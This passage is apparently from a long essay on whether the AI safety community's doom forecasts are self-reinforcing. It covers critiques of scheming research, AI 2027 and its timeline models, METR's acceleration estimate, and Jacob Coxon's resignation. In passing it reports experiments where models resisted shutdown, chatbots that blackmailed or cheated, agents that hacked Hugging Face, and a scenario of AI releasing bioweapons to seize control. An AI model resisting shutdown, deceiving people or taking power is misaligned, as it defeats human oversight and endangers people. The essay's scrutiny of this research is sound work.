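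The community also restricts who can post in some of its venues. Anyone can post on LessWrong, but membership of its offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, requires the trust of existing members. People can earn that trust by posting good work on LessWrong, but working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify.

Ford's last complaint is about peer review. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, had asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. They answered that they were too busy, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and, more worryingly, that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. The head of Apollo Research, a safety organisation, gave Ford a better reason, that even a fast conference takes three months and AI changes too quickly for that. Peer review is also in poor shape across computer science, where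 overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. The safety community therefore loses less by skipping it than it would in a field like medicine, but it still loses one of the few occasions on which strangers have to read its work.

### What chimpanzees have to do with it

Ford quotes *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that works closely with the safety community. In it, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues reviewed research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. They compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

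The attempts to teach chimpanzees sign language began with great excitement. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The researchers had raised the animals almost as their own children, and they wrote down the most impressive moments without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped for success, then recorded every session with a chimpanzee named Nim and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim had mostly been producing strings of signs until food arrived. Funding for the field collapsed after these findings.

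Summerfield and colleagues saw similar habits in research on scheming. Many claims relied on striking anecdotes, and many experiments had no proper control. In some, researchers told a model to achieve a goal at all costs, also told it to shut down, and reported that it resisted shutdown. As a control, Summerfield and colleagues suggested testing whether a model wavers just as much when given contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it does, the shutdown result may show only that conflicting instructions confuse the model.

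Summerfield's team claims that a "small set of overlapping authors" wrote most of the papers it reviewed, and that these authors belong to a tight-knit group that had already argued that superintelligence could come soon. People who are sincerely worried may read too much into a worrying result, and colleagues who share the worry are less likely to object. As far as the team could see, none of the main studies had yet gone through formal peer review.

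They did not count the overlap, so the reader has to take "small" on trust. They also insisted that scheming might be real, and said they wanted better methods because the danger deserved to be taken seriously. One of the Anthropic researchers whose work they criticised agreed publicly that the field had been vague about what would count as evidence, but objected to their account of his team's experiment. Apes never learned language, but AI systems have since done things outside artificial experiments that worry even sceptics, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, so the danger may be real even if the researchers studying it are biased.

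### Two ways for agreement to mislead

Close ties among forecasters can make many opinions worth little more than a few. Two simple illustrations, with invented numbers, show how large the effect could be.

One mechanism is an information cascade, in which people copy earlier opinions and stop adding evidence of their own. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and each person privately gets a clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time. People answer in turn, hearing the earlier answers but not the clues behind them. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own clue.

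The first person announces whatever their clue suggests. If the second agrees, a third person whose clue points the other way is outnumbered two to one and sensibly joins the majority. So does the fourth, and from then on nobody's answer reveals anything about their clue. If the first two people disagree, they cancel out and the process starts again with the third. The first two clues are both wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both right 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). The chance that the group ends up wrong is therefore:

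0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 16%

The group's chance of being wrong stays at about 16% however large it grows, because on average it uses the clues of only three or four people. This happens even though nobody in the example is foolish or dishonest. If 21 people had written down their answers separately and then voted, the majority would have been wrong less than 3% of the time, and a larger group would have done better still.

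In the example, people hear answers without the reasons behind them. But LessWrong users often publish thousands of words of reasons, and a reader who can check those reasons doesn't have to copy the answer. The example better fits a p(doom) given without reasons, as when somebody repeats one at a party or reads it off a list.

People can also share an error without copying anyone's answer, for instance because they all learned the subject from the same few books. Suppose 20 forecasters have errors of the same typical size, and any two forecasters' errors correlate at 0.5. Averaging their forecasts removes the mistakes that are peculiar to each person but not the mistake they have in common. The number of independent forecasters whose average would be equally accurate is:

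20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9

The 20 people carry about as much information as two. Adding more people hardly helps unless the correlation falls:

| Correlation between errors | 20 forecasters are worth | 1,000 forecasters are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

*Building the field of AI safety* counts a few dozen people working full time on the risks of advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025, and attributes much of the growth to active recruitment and training. The newcomers' agreement with the community's views adds little evidence for those views if they learned the subject from existing members, but it could add a lot if they brought different training and doubts.

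Nobody knows the real correlation for either the AI safety community or its critics. Superforecasters may well have a high correlation too, since as a group they underestimated AI on all four of the 2022 tournament's early questions about AI progress.

### "A niche subculture"

In April 2025 Yarrow Bouchard predicted on the Effective Altruism Forum that there would be no artificial general intelligence by 2030. One of Bouchard's reasons was that the people forecasting it seemed less like a scientific community than "a niche subculture" closed to even gentle criticism. Bouchard described something close to a cascade, in which members kept "saying increasingly small numbers to each other", from ten years down to five, three and then two.

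Several people objected. One called the description very uncharitable and pointed out that the three most cited AI scientists also expected powerful AI fairly soon. A researcher who shared Bouchard's doubt that present methods would lead to general intelligence replied that he had just discussed it with a couple of dozen safety researchers at an effective altruism conference. Nearly all were so keen to hear his reasons that he got tired of repeating them, and most had serious counterarguments ready. But a number of newcomers had apparently never considered that present methods might not be enough.

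Bouchard took the newcomers as confirmation, and asked how anyone in a healthy intellectual community could have missed such a common view. I think both were right about different people. Experienced researchers knew the objection and had rejected it, while some recruits had learned the conclusion before learning that anyone disputed it. People who run the recruiting have also worried about this. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that organisers want to bring people in, are often not experts, and have little incentive to check whether their arguments are sound.

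The researcher also asked how Bouchard could tell people who only pretend to listen from people who listen and still disagree. Bouchard conceded that there was no fully impartial way to do it. The shrinking timelines are just as ambiguous. Forecasters might have kept shortening them because they copied one another, or because AI kept advancing faster than they had expected, as it did. Bouchard's view in that post that progress was slow and incremental now looks wrong.

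### Dissent, prizes and newcomers

Defenders of the community often point to how much its members argue. Garfinkel, Sempere and Carlsmith all published doubts about its central arguments, and *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with 17 people in the field, devotes one of its three parts to the movement's mistakes. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the community silences all dissent. But the dissent has mostly been about how large the danger is. When someone who gives a 10% chance of doom counts as a sceptic, an insider may hear plenty of debate and still rarely meet anyone who puts the chance at 0.1%.

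The wide spread of estimates is a better reply to the charge of copying. Carlsmith and Soares worked through the same six steps and got 5% and 69%, whereas a cascade would have produced estimates closer together. The spread doesn't rule out a shared error, though, because it measures only how people differ. If everyone's estimate were ten times too high, the estimates could still range widely.

The community's funders have also offered large prizes for showing that they are wrong. In 2022, Nick Beckstead's *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* announced the contest that Bates entered, with prizes from $15,000 to $1.5 million. The contest included $200,000 for a definitive critique of the fund's position, even if the fund was not persuaded, and let a panel of superforecasters judge entries too. After FTX went bankrupt, Beckstead, who had left the fund, wrote that the prizes would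 probably never be paid.

Open Philanthropy ran its own contest the following year and received 135 entries. It gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters had put the risk of extinction far below the figures common among people Open Philanthropy funded. Open Philanthropy had not paid for the tournament, but had since recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research. Few foundations reward people for evidence against the foundation's own priorities, so this counts in the community's favour. But it also leaves the critics dependent on the same donor, and a contest every year or two doesn't replace a group of people paid to be sceptical whatever the donor thinks.

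That dependence has been weakening. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, the field once had one main donor, but government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, and safety start-ups have raised about $268 million from investors. One reader who replied to Transformer thought most of Ford's criticisms were a few years out of date, and mentioned an organisation that advertises on LinkedIn to bring in people from outside the rationalist and effective altruist communities. Another pointed out that most MATS scholars publish at mainstream conferences and that Britain's AI Security Institute had put £15 million into a research fund that attracted academics. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years.

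All this should make people's errors less correlated, but perhaps slowly. A professor who takes up alignment because it now has funding and students still has to learn the subject, and the obvious reading list comes from the people who entered the field first.

The reader who called Ford's criticisms dated also doubted that academia would come out ahead in a fair comparison. Every specialism is close-knit. Cardiologists train one another and review one another's grants, and nobody takes this as a reason to doubt that heart disease is real. But cardiologists eventually find out if a treatment doesn't work, because their patients die. People who forecast human extinction get no such correction, so they depend more on criticism from people unlike themselves. This lack of correction is a stronger reason for concern than the community's friendships. It is less of a problem for forecasts of AI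 progress, which have been tested quickly, and there the sceptics have mostly been the ones proved wrong.

### How to measure it

People who join the community may become more worried because the arguments are good, or because everyone around them is worried. A direct test of self-reinforcement would have to separate these two explanations. A survey of current members can't do this, and it leaves out people who heard the arguments, found them silly and left.

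Organisers of AI safety courses with more applicants than places could test whether people become more worried because of the arguments or because of the company. They could choose by lottery among applicants who are about equally qualified, ask all of them beforehand how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, and ask again a year later, including those who didn't get in or dropped out. They could also give some of the people they turn away the same readings, together with the best replies from sceptics, to study alone. If those who read alone became as worried as those who took the course, the arguments would explain the change. If only those who took the course became more worried, that would be the first direct support for the charge of insularity.

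For this study, about 170 people in each condition would usually be enough to detect the difference if 40% of those who read alone and 55% of those in the group ended up giving at least a 10% chance of doom. A cheaper experiment would show a random half of respondents what other members had said before asking for their own figure, and measure how far the answers moved.

Neither experiment would show whether the group's shared estimate is too high. To find out, researchers would need many forecasts by the same people on questions that have since resolved, so that they could measure how strongly forecasters' errors are correlated inside and outside the community. The 2022 tournament has begun to provide such data, but its AI results so far are too few and too similar for researchers to conclude much from them.

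## 2025 to 2026: AI 2027, its critics and its changing dates

Critics had long asked for a doom forecast with dates and numbers that people could start checking within months, and *AI 2027* provided one. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month story, with technical appendices meant to show that the story was plausible. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

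Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, summarises the scenario. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research, which produces still better AI, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. China steals the leading American system, and both countries cut corners on safety to stay ahead. If the AI has the wrong goals, it could move against humans as early as 2030, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. If it has the right goals, a few dozen technology bosses and government officials end up with most of the power.

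Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the co-authors, had better credentials as forecasters than most people who predict doom. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account that Alexander thought got nearly everything right up to early 2025. It did put American limits on chip exports to China about two years too late, and it expected a rise in AI propaganda that never came. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he wrote it, and he left in 2024 after a public quarrel. Lifland ranked first in a forecasting programme run by RAND, an American research institute. Alexander was praising his own co-authors, and people who made worse predictions in 2021 have had much less attention since. Still, the complaint that doom forecasters have no record doesn't apply to either Kokotajlo or Lifland.

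The title misled many readers, because 2027 was only the most likely year. Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028, and his colleagues' medians were later still. A median can fall after the most likely year because the possible dates extend far into the future but can't fall in the past. Suppose someone gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% each to 2028 and 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. Their most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative chance doesn't pass 50% until 2029. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one in five chance of things going at least that quickly.

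### A curve that reaches infinity

The appendix on timelines forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, roughly an AI that does an AI company's programming 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as people. It relied on a measure from METR called the time horizon. An AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR had found that time horizons were doubling at a regular rate, so the simpler of the appendix's two methods needed only a starting time horizon, a doubling time and the time horizon a superhuman coder would have.

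The AI 2027 timelines forecast started from tasks that take a person 15 minutes, which it took as AI's level in 2025, and assumed that this length doubled about every 4.5 months. Lifland set the endpoint at tasks that would take a person ten years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic set it at six weeks. They gave about 40% probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and about 40% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They then ran the calculation many times with slightly different numbers, allowing for AI speeding up its own development.

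In June 2025 titotal, who is a computational physicist, took this model apart in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The main target was the second curve. If doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65 and so on, even an endless series of them takes a limited time:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

So the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user started the simulation from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026.

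We can see why by working out how long each curve takes to reach the finishing line. These figures assume 2,000 working hours a year and leave out any speed-up from AI doing research:

| Starting time horizon | Finishing line | Months needed, exponential | Months needed, superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 weeks (Jurkovic) | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years (Lifland) | 73 | 37 |
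| 15 nanoseconds | 6 weeks | 206 | 45 |

On the superexponential curve, making AI 60 billion times worse at the start delays the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by only 16 months, so the date depends far more on the choice of curve than on the measurements. The model also includes an exponential curve, which does depend on the starting point. In the nanosecond experiment, the median date moved out to 2035, although the peak of the distribution did not move.

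Because a strange curve could still be correct, titotal examined the arguments for it. AI 2027 had argued that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about half as hard as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. titotal doubted this, since AI learns from examples and the internet has far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. Another argument for the curve was that companies now released models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this counted against the curve, because it would make recent progress look faster than it was.

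The model also fit the past poorly. Run backwards, its allowance for AI-assisted research implied that progress was already more than 50% faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic himself thought AI tools had sped up one part of the work by 3% to 30%. The graph that the team had shared on social media was not the output of any version of the model. Early versions of the graph left out the two oldest data points, which made the curve look better.

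The second and more elaborate method used scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The authors fitted a curve to the scores to find when AI would match the best human, but the simulation instead used a date typed in by each forecaster. titotal accused the team of leaving this out of the write-up, then found it in a table and apologised.

With only 11 data points, many curves fit about equally well if one can find a reason to ignore the awkward points. titotal drew six and endorsed none of them:

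| Assumption about time horizons | Reaches Jurkovic's line | Reaches Lifland's line |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve, with AI-assisted research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The fast growth of 2024–25 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
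| Progress levels off | never | never |

Five of the six curves reach both lines within about ten years, so the critique does not support the idea that superhuman coders are far off. titotal complained that people were making life decisions based on a "shoddy toy model" that looked like rigorous research.

### The reply

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They withdrew the argument about release dates, apologised for the graph and agreed that RE-Bench might not belong in the model. By then Lifland had made a new version of the model with medians of 2029 and 2030, which still gave a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. They first said the critique wouldn't move their overall median much, but Lifland later edited this to say that it might.

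They still thought a model that guessed at important factors was better than one that left them out, because hardly any data exist on some of the most important ones, such as how much AI will speed up AI research. They called theirs the "least bad" timelines model available and invited others to build a better one.

One LessWrong reader wrote that if forecasters choose a function that is very sensitive to its settings, and then choose the settings that feel right, "you might as well draw the graph by hand". The reader gave some weight to the authors' intuitions, because they had a good record, but thought the appendix had presented those intuitions as something else. Another reader saw the model as a check that the story didn't contradict known trends, and had never thought the authors' beliefs came from it.

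Lifland granted that people could have come away with the wrong impression and considered adding a disclaimer. He hesitated because he thought a disclaimer might push "non-rationalists too much toward thinking it's useless", and admitted that this could be motivated reasoning. But outsiders had the most to gain from a warning, because they were the readers least able to see how much of the model was guesswork.

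Others defended the model more mildly. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* welcomed the substance of titotal's critique but argued that it sometimes demanded too close a match with past data, and objected to the word "bad" in the critique's title. *The practical value of flawed models* accepted much of the critique, and its author had already set the probability of the superexponential curve to about zero when trying out the code. As its title suggests, the post still defended such models as useful.

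In the Hacker News discussion, which the site frontpage reproduces, one user had checked parts of titotal's mathematics and found them sound. Another objected to extending the trend, arguing that a five-year task needs far more human direction than a ten-minute one. A third thought the two sides hardly disagreed, since both seemed to expect superhuman AI between 2027 and 2032, until someone pointed out that titotal had given no dates.

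One user with a p(doom) above 90% disliked *AI 2027* for a different reason, arguing that precise dates give critics details to pick at, and that critics then dismiss the underlying danger too. Another reader had the opposite reaction. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had seemed to be about a distant future, but *AI 2027*, which they read the same week they first tried an AI coding agent, made the risk seem worth planning for. Both reactions are believable, and they point to an awkward choice for forecasters, because the details that persuade readers are also the ones most likely to be wrong.

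### Later, then sooner

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's whole programming staff, will arrive. It still starts from METR's time horizons, but it also accounts for limits on computing power and for research ideas getting harder to find. With Lifland's median settings, the old model had given January 2027 for a superhuman coder on the superexponential curve, while the new one gave December 2031.

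New data explained little of this five-year change. About two years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate programming. The old model had a bug in this estimate, and the team had also assumed, without noticing, that progress would not get harder as the easy discoveries ran out. In June, titotal had reported problems in the same part of the model, and the team had replied that the speed-up seemed "pretty reasonable intuitively".

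Kwa, who works on time horizons at METR, pointed out in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that one setting in the new model could move its forecast date for the automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. The setting controls how quickly doublings get easier, and Kwa thought there was little data to determine its value.

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, which gave the 65% figure. They had predicted that AI would score 85% on a popular programming test by the middle of 2025, but it scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. Measured by METR's time horizons, progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the faulty graph they had shared. So from the same measurements, a supporter could have cited the model to argue that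 progress was on schedule, and a critic could have cited the graph to argue that it was a third slower than predicted.

Then the dates began to move closer again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold from three-year tasks to one-year tasks because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him. The first change follows from measurements, but the second is a judgment that another forecaster might not have made. That same month, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, so this team wasn't alone in thinking progress had sped up.

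In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. They also added a simpler method of forecasting the automated coder, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that the speed-up was then 2x and thought the automated coder would correspond to 20x. He assumed that the excess over 1x would double every five months. The excess would then grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

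Critics can argue with this forecast more easily than with a curve that reaches infinity because they can see which numbers to dispute, most obviously the present speed-up from AI. A METR study had measured a speed-up of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff's subjective estimates had averaged 4x. Starting from 1.2x moves the forecast date to spring 2029, while starting from 4x moves it to autumn 2027.

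These are the two main authors' median dates, after adjusting the models by judgment:

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row is a bigger change than it looks. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than an automated coder because it must also choose research directions as well as the best humans do. In August, Lifland gave the automated coder a 50% chance of arriving by January 2030. Less than three months later, he expected the superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

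### METR's estimate

The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared five days before the team's update. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewing about fifteen people at Anthropic and examining internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising.

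The figure is based mainly on an index that combines scores from many tests. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to do the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The difference might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

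METR then guessed that AI itself caused "perhaps" 80% of the current acceleration, and called this judgment substantially uncertain. Lifland and colleagues combined the two numbers into a 1.7x speed-up due to AI. Their result matches a simple rule, raising the overall speed-up to the power of AI's share (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). The same rule shows how much depends on the guess:

| Overall speed-up | If AI caused 50% of it | If AI caused 80% of it |
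|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.1x | 1.2x |
| 2x | 1.4x | 1.7x |
| 3x | 1.7x | 2.4x |

The speed-up due to AI would be about 1.3x if we take the 1.4x figure for all developers and the 80% share. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15x and 1.3x for the year, so on this reading the report would hardly have been a surprise.

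Outsiders can't settle which reading is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers. METR described what the redactions covered and said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic was about to go public, which gave it a commercial reason to welcome a report of rapid progress. But METR took no payment from Anthropic, and METR's researchers had not expected much acceleration, so they are less likely to have talked themselves into finding it.

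The result surprised the *AI 2027* team even more. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, had put the probability of a speed-up of 1.7x or more by November 2026 at under 4%. Either something unlikely had happened, METR's estimate was too high, or the model was wrong. The team mostly thought the model was wrong and looked for the error, but reached no firm conclusions.

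They nevertheless kept using the model. They threw out all its simulated futures except those with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026, and the median date for a superhuman AI researcher in the rest was February 2027. This filtering is less convincing here than as a normal update to a trusted model, because the model's makers had thought the remaining futures very unlikely. Keeping only the futures that also had a 1.2x speed-up in May made the median date later. Simpler extrapolations, which don't rely on the full model, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and these are probably the better reason to take 2027 seriously. The team also warned that it had published in a hurry and might have made errors.

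If METR is right, AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, so the original, despite its buggy model, was closer on this point than its careful replacement. That doesn't show the original method was sound, since it could have produced an early date from almost any data.

Faster research also does not show that catastrophe is near. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in July was low, although those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

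### Can the forecast fail?

Repeatedly changing the predicted date of a disaster invites suspicion, and in mid-2025 Valentine, a long-standing member of the rationalist community, voiced that suspicion in *Consider chilling out in 2028*. A friend had compared talk of AI doom to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but loops. Valentine guessed that in 2028 people would say that timelines were a little longer than they had thought, but that AGI was still just around the corner. He suspected that some of the dread came from private pain, and asked the community to agree in advance to stop and reconsider its focus on doom if 2028 felt basically like 2025.

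The first reply objected to the date. Most people the commenter knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 most likely, and hardly any of them expected something terrible by 2028, so a quiet 2028 would refute very little. Another reader predicted that both sides would feel vindicated. A third thought outsiders misunderstood what the community believed because startling forecasts get more attention than cautious ones. This reader suggested that if 2028 turned out quiet, people should at least stop trusting whatever process had brought *AI 2027* to their notice.

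The replies are fair, but they also show why critics get frustrated. A community can promote its most alarming forecast and, when that forecast fails, point out that most members never believed it. The remedy is to hold named people to the numbers they published, which *AI 2027* has made possible.

The predicted wait has changed in length, whereas a forecast that behaved like a Shepard tone would keep disaster about the same distance away. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was about four years away in December 2025, a little over two years away in April and 15 months away in August. The wait had shrunk by more than two and a half years in eight months. Before that, the dates had moved later. He had also said in December what evidence would change his forecast, including whether AI companies' revenue roughly quadrupled in 2026 or only doubled. He seems to be responding to evidence,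 though perhaps too strongly in November, when so much depended on one report.

A forecast that covers a wide range of dates is also harder to prove wrong. In August Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, so he will look badly wrong if none exists by then. Lifland's equivalent date was October 2070, so the same test of his forecast is more than 40 years away. November's forecast is much easier to test, because all the authors said the superhuman researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

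AI 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a deliberate slowdown in September 2026. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, the authors may be able to say that companies held back, perhaps because of warnings like theirs. Valentine had foreseen this problem and hoped people could agree beforehand on how to tell a forecast that failed because people heeded it from one that was simply wrong. The authors could avoid much of it by saying now how large a slowdown would excuse a miss.

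The charge of unfalsifiability has more force against the other half of the forecast, that very capable AI would be disastrous. Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining evidence only after it comes in. They say the two didn't foresee language models, or that AI with today's abilities would be so easy to make friendly, and then said their theory had allowed for this all along. The book's online appendix lists chatbots that blackmailed, cheated or praised Hitler as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that humans do all of these things. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this missed the point, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims could be just as dangerous.

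Barnett and colleagues also reject the book's claim that humanity gets only one try. Like Garfinkel, they expect engineers to find and fix faults along the way. They expect this to happen during a long middle stage in which AI, like Microsoft today, can resist people in some ways but cannot take over the world. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, fixes that work during the middle stage may fail when it ends, and a long run of successes would be only weak evidence of safety.

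*AI 2027*'s grades don't help to decide between them, because they cover test scores, revenue and computing power. The arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would confirm the forecast of ability, but if such systems then worked for a year or two without trying to seize power, that should count against the forecast of disaster. The authors could write down in advance how much it should count, as they did with the dates.

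## September to December 2026: the dispute reaches the general public

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. By 13 September the thread had 169 million views, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

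Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan under which the company would keep building.

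Coxon and Hubinger made different forecasts. Coxon gave a date but no probability, while Hubinger's forecast covered the ten years to 2036. paddo summarised Hubinger as saying "over 10% this decade", which is a much more alarming claim because it puts the same risk into fewer years. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030.

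Coxon also tried to explain why people who fear AI go on building it. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really grasped the stakes. Those at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. He wanted American companies to agree to slow down, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Senator Bernie Sanders said the next day that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

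### What an insider can know

In 2015 Yann LeCun dismissed people who worried about AI by saying that most of them were not AI researchers. Hubinger was one, and some critics now made the opposite complaint, that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. Philip Ball had already argued this in September. In October his *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* added that the industry had spent years setting the terms of the debate. Ball argued that it had taught the public to believe in brilliant men whose machines nobody else could understand, so journalists assumed that the people making the technology must know best. The presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* could only say "Wow. Oh my god" when Geoffrey Hinton said on the programme that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

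Ball found it odd that Coxon, a "junior researcher", had set off the panic. Marcus, who rejects most of Coxon's conclusions, called it absurd to describe Coxon as entry-level after more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. But what Coxon was in a position to know matters more than his rank. When CNN asked him how AI might cause human extinction, he cited the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face that summer. Ball observed that anyone who had read the news could have given that answer.

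Hubinger's admission in his post that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence deserved more of the headlines than his 10% figure. His job puts him in a good position to know whether such a plan exists, and the admission is more credible because it embarrasses his employer. His job qualifies him much less to estimate the 10% figure, which depends on how systems that nobody has built yet would behave and on how governments, armies and ordinary people would respond. Ball complained that no one seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at it.

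Marcus had a similar objection to the forecasters generally. He expects superintelligent machines eventually, but says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how they would kill every last human, and thinks doomers know nothing about how wars work. *AI 2027* does describe a method, in which the AI secretly releases biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. But the story covers this in a few sentences, and a military planner or an epidemiologist would want much more detail.

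Ball applies the same standard to optimists, as any critic who discounts insiders' predictions of extinction should. He notes that drug developers are dismayed when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind predicts that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade.

### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Ball thinks that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. Many others suspect a corporate motive, and Alexander's "AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot" replies to them. It describes three versions of the accusation. In the first, the companies warn of doom to advertise their products, since an AI capable of killing everyone would also be capable of office work. In the second, they want to draw attention away from present harms, such as plagiarism and water use. In the third, they want regulatory capture, the motive that Hacker News users suspected in 2023. Alexander calls all three clearly false and offers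 three arguments against them.

He argues first that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside. The AI Impacts survey, most of whose respondents were academics, is part of his evidence. He also cites Hinton and Bengio, and several people who gave up jobs at AI companies:

- Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and later spoke of a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level.
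- Daniel Kokotajlo, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, risked $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to promise not to criticise the company.
- Coxon probably gave up millions too.

People rarely pay that much to advertise a former employer's product, so this is strong evidence that the worry is sincere. Alexander doesn't fully support the phrase "just as worried", because he gives figures for academics but none for company staff.

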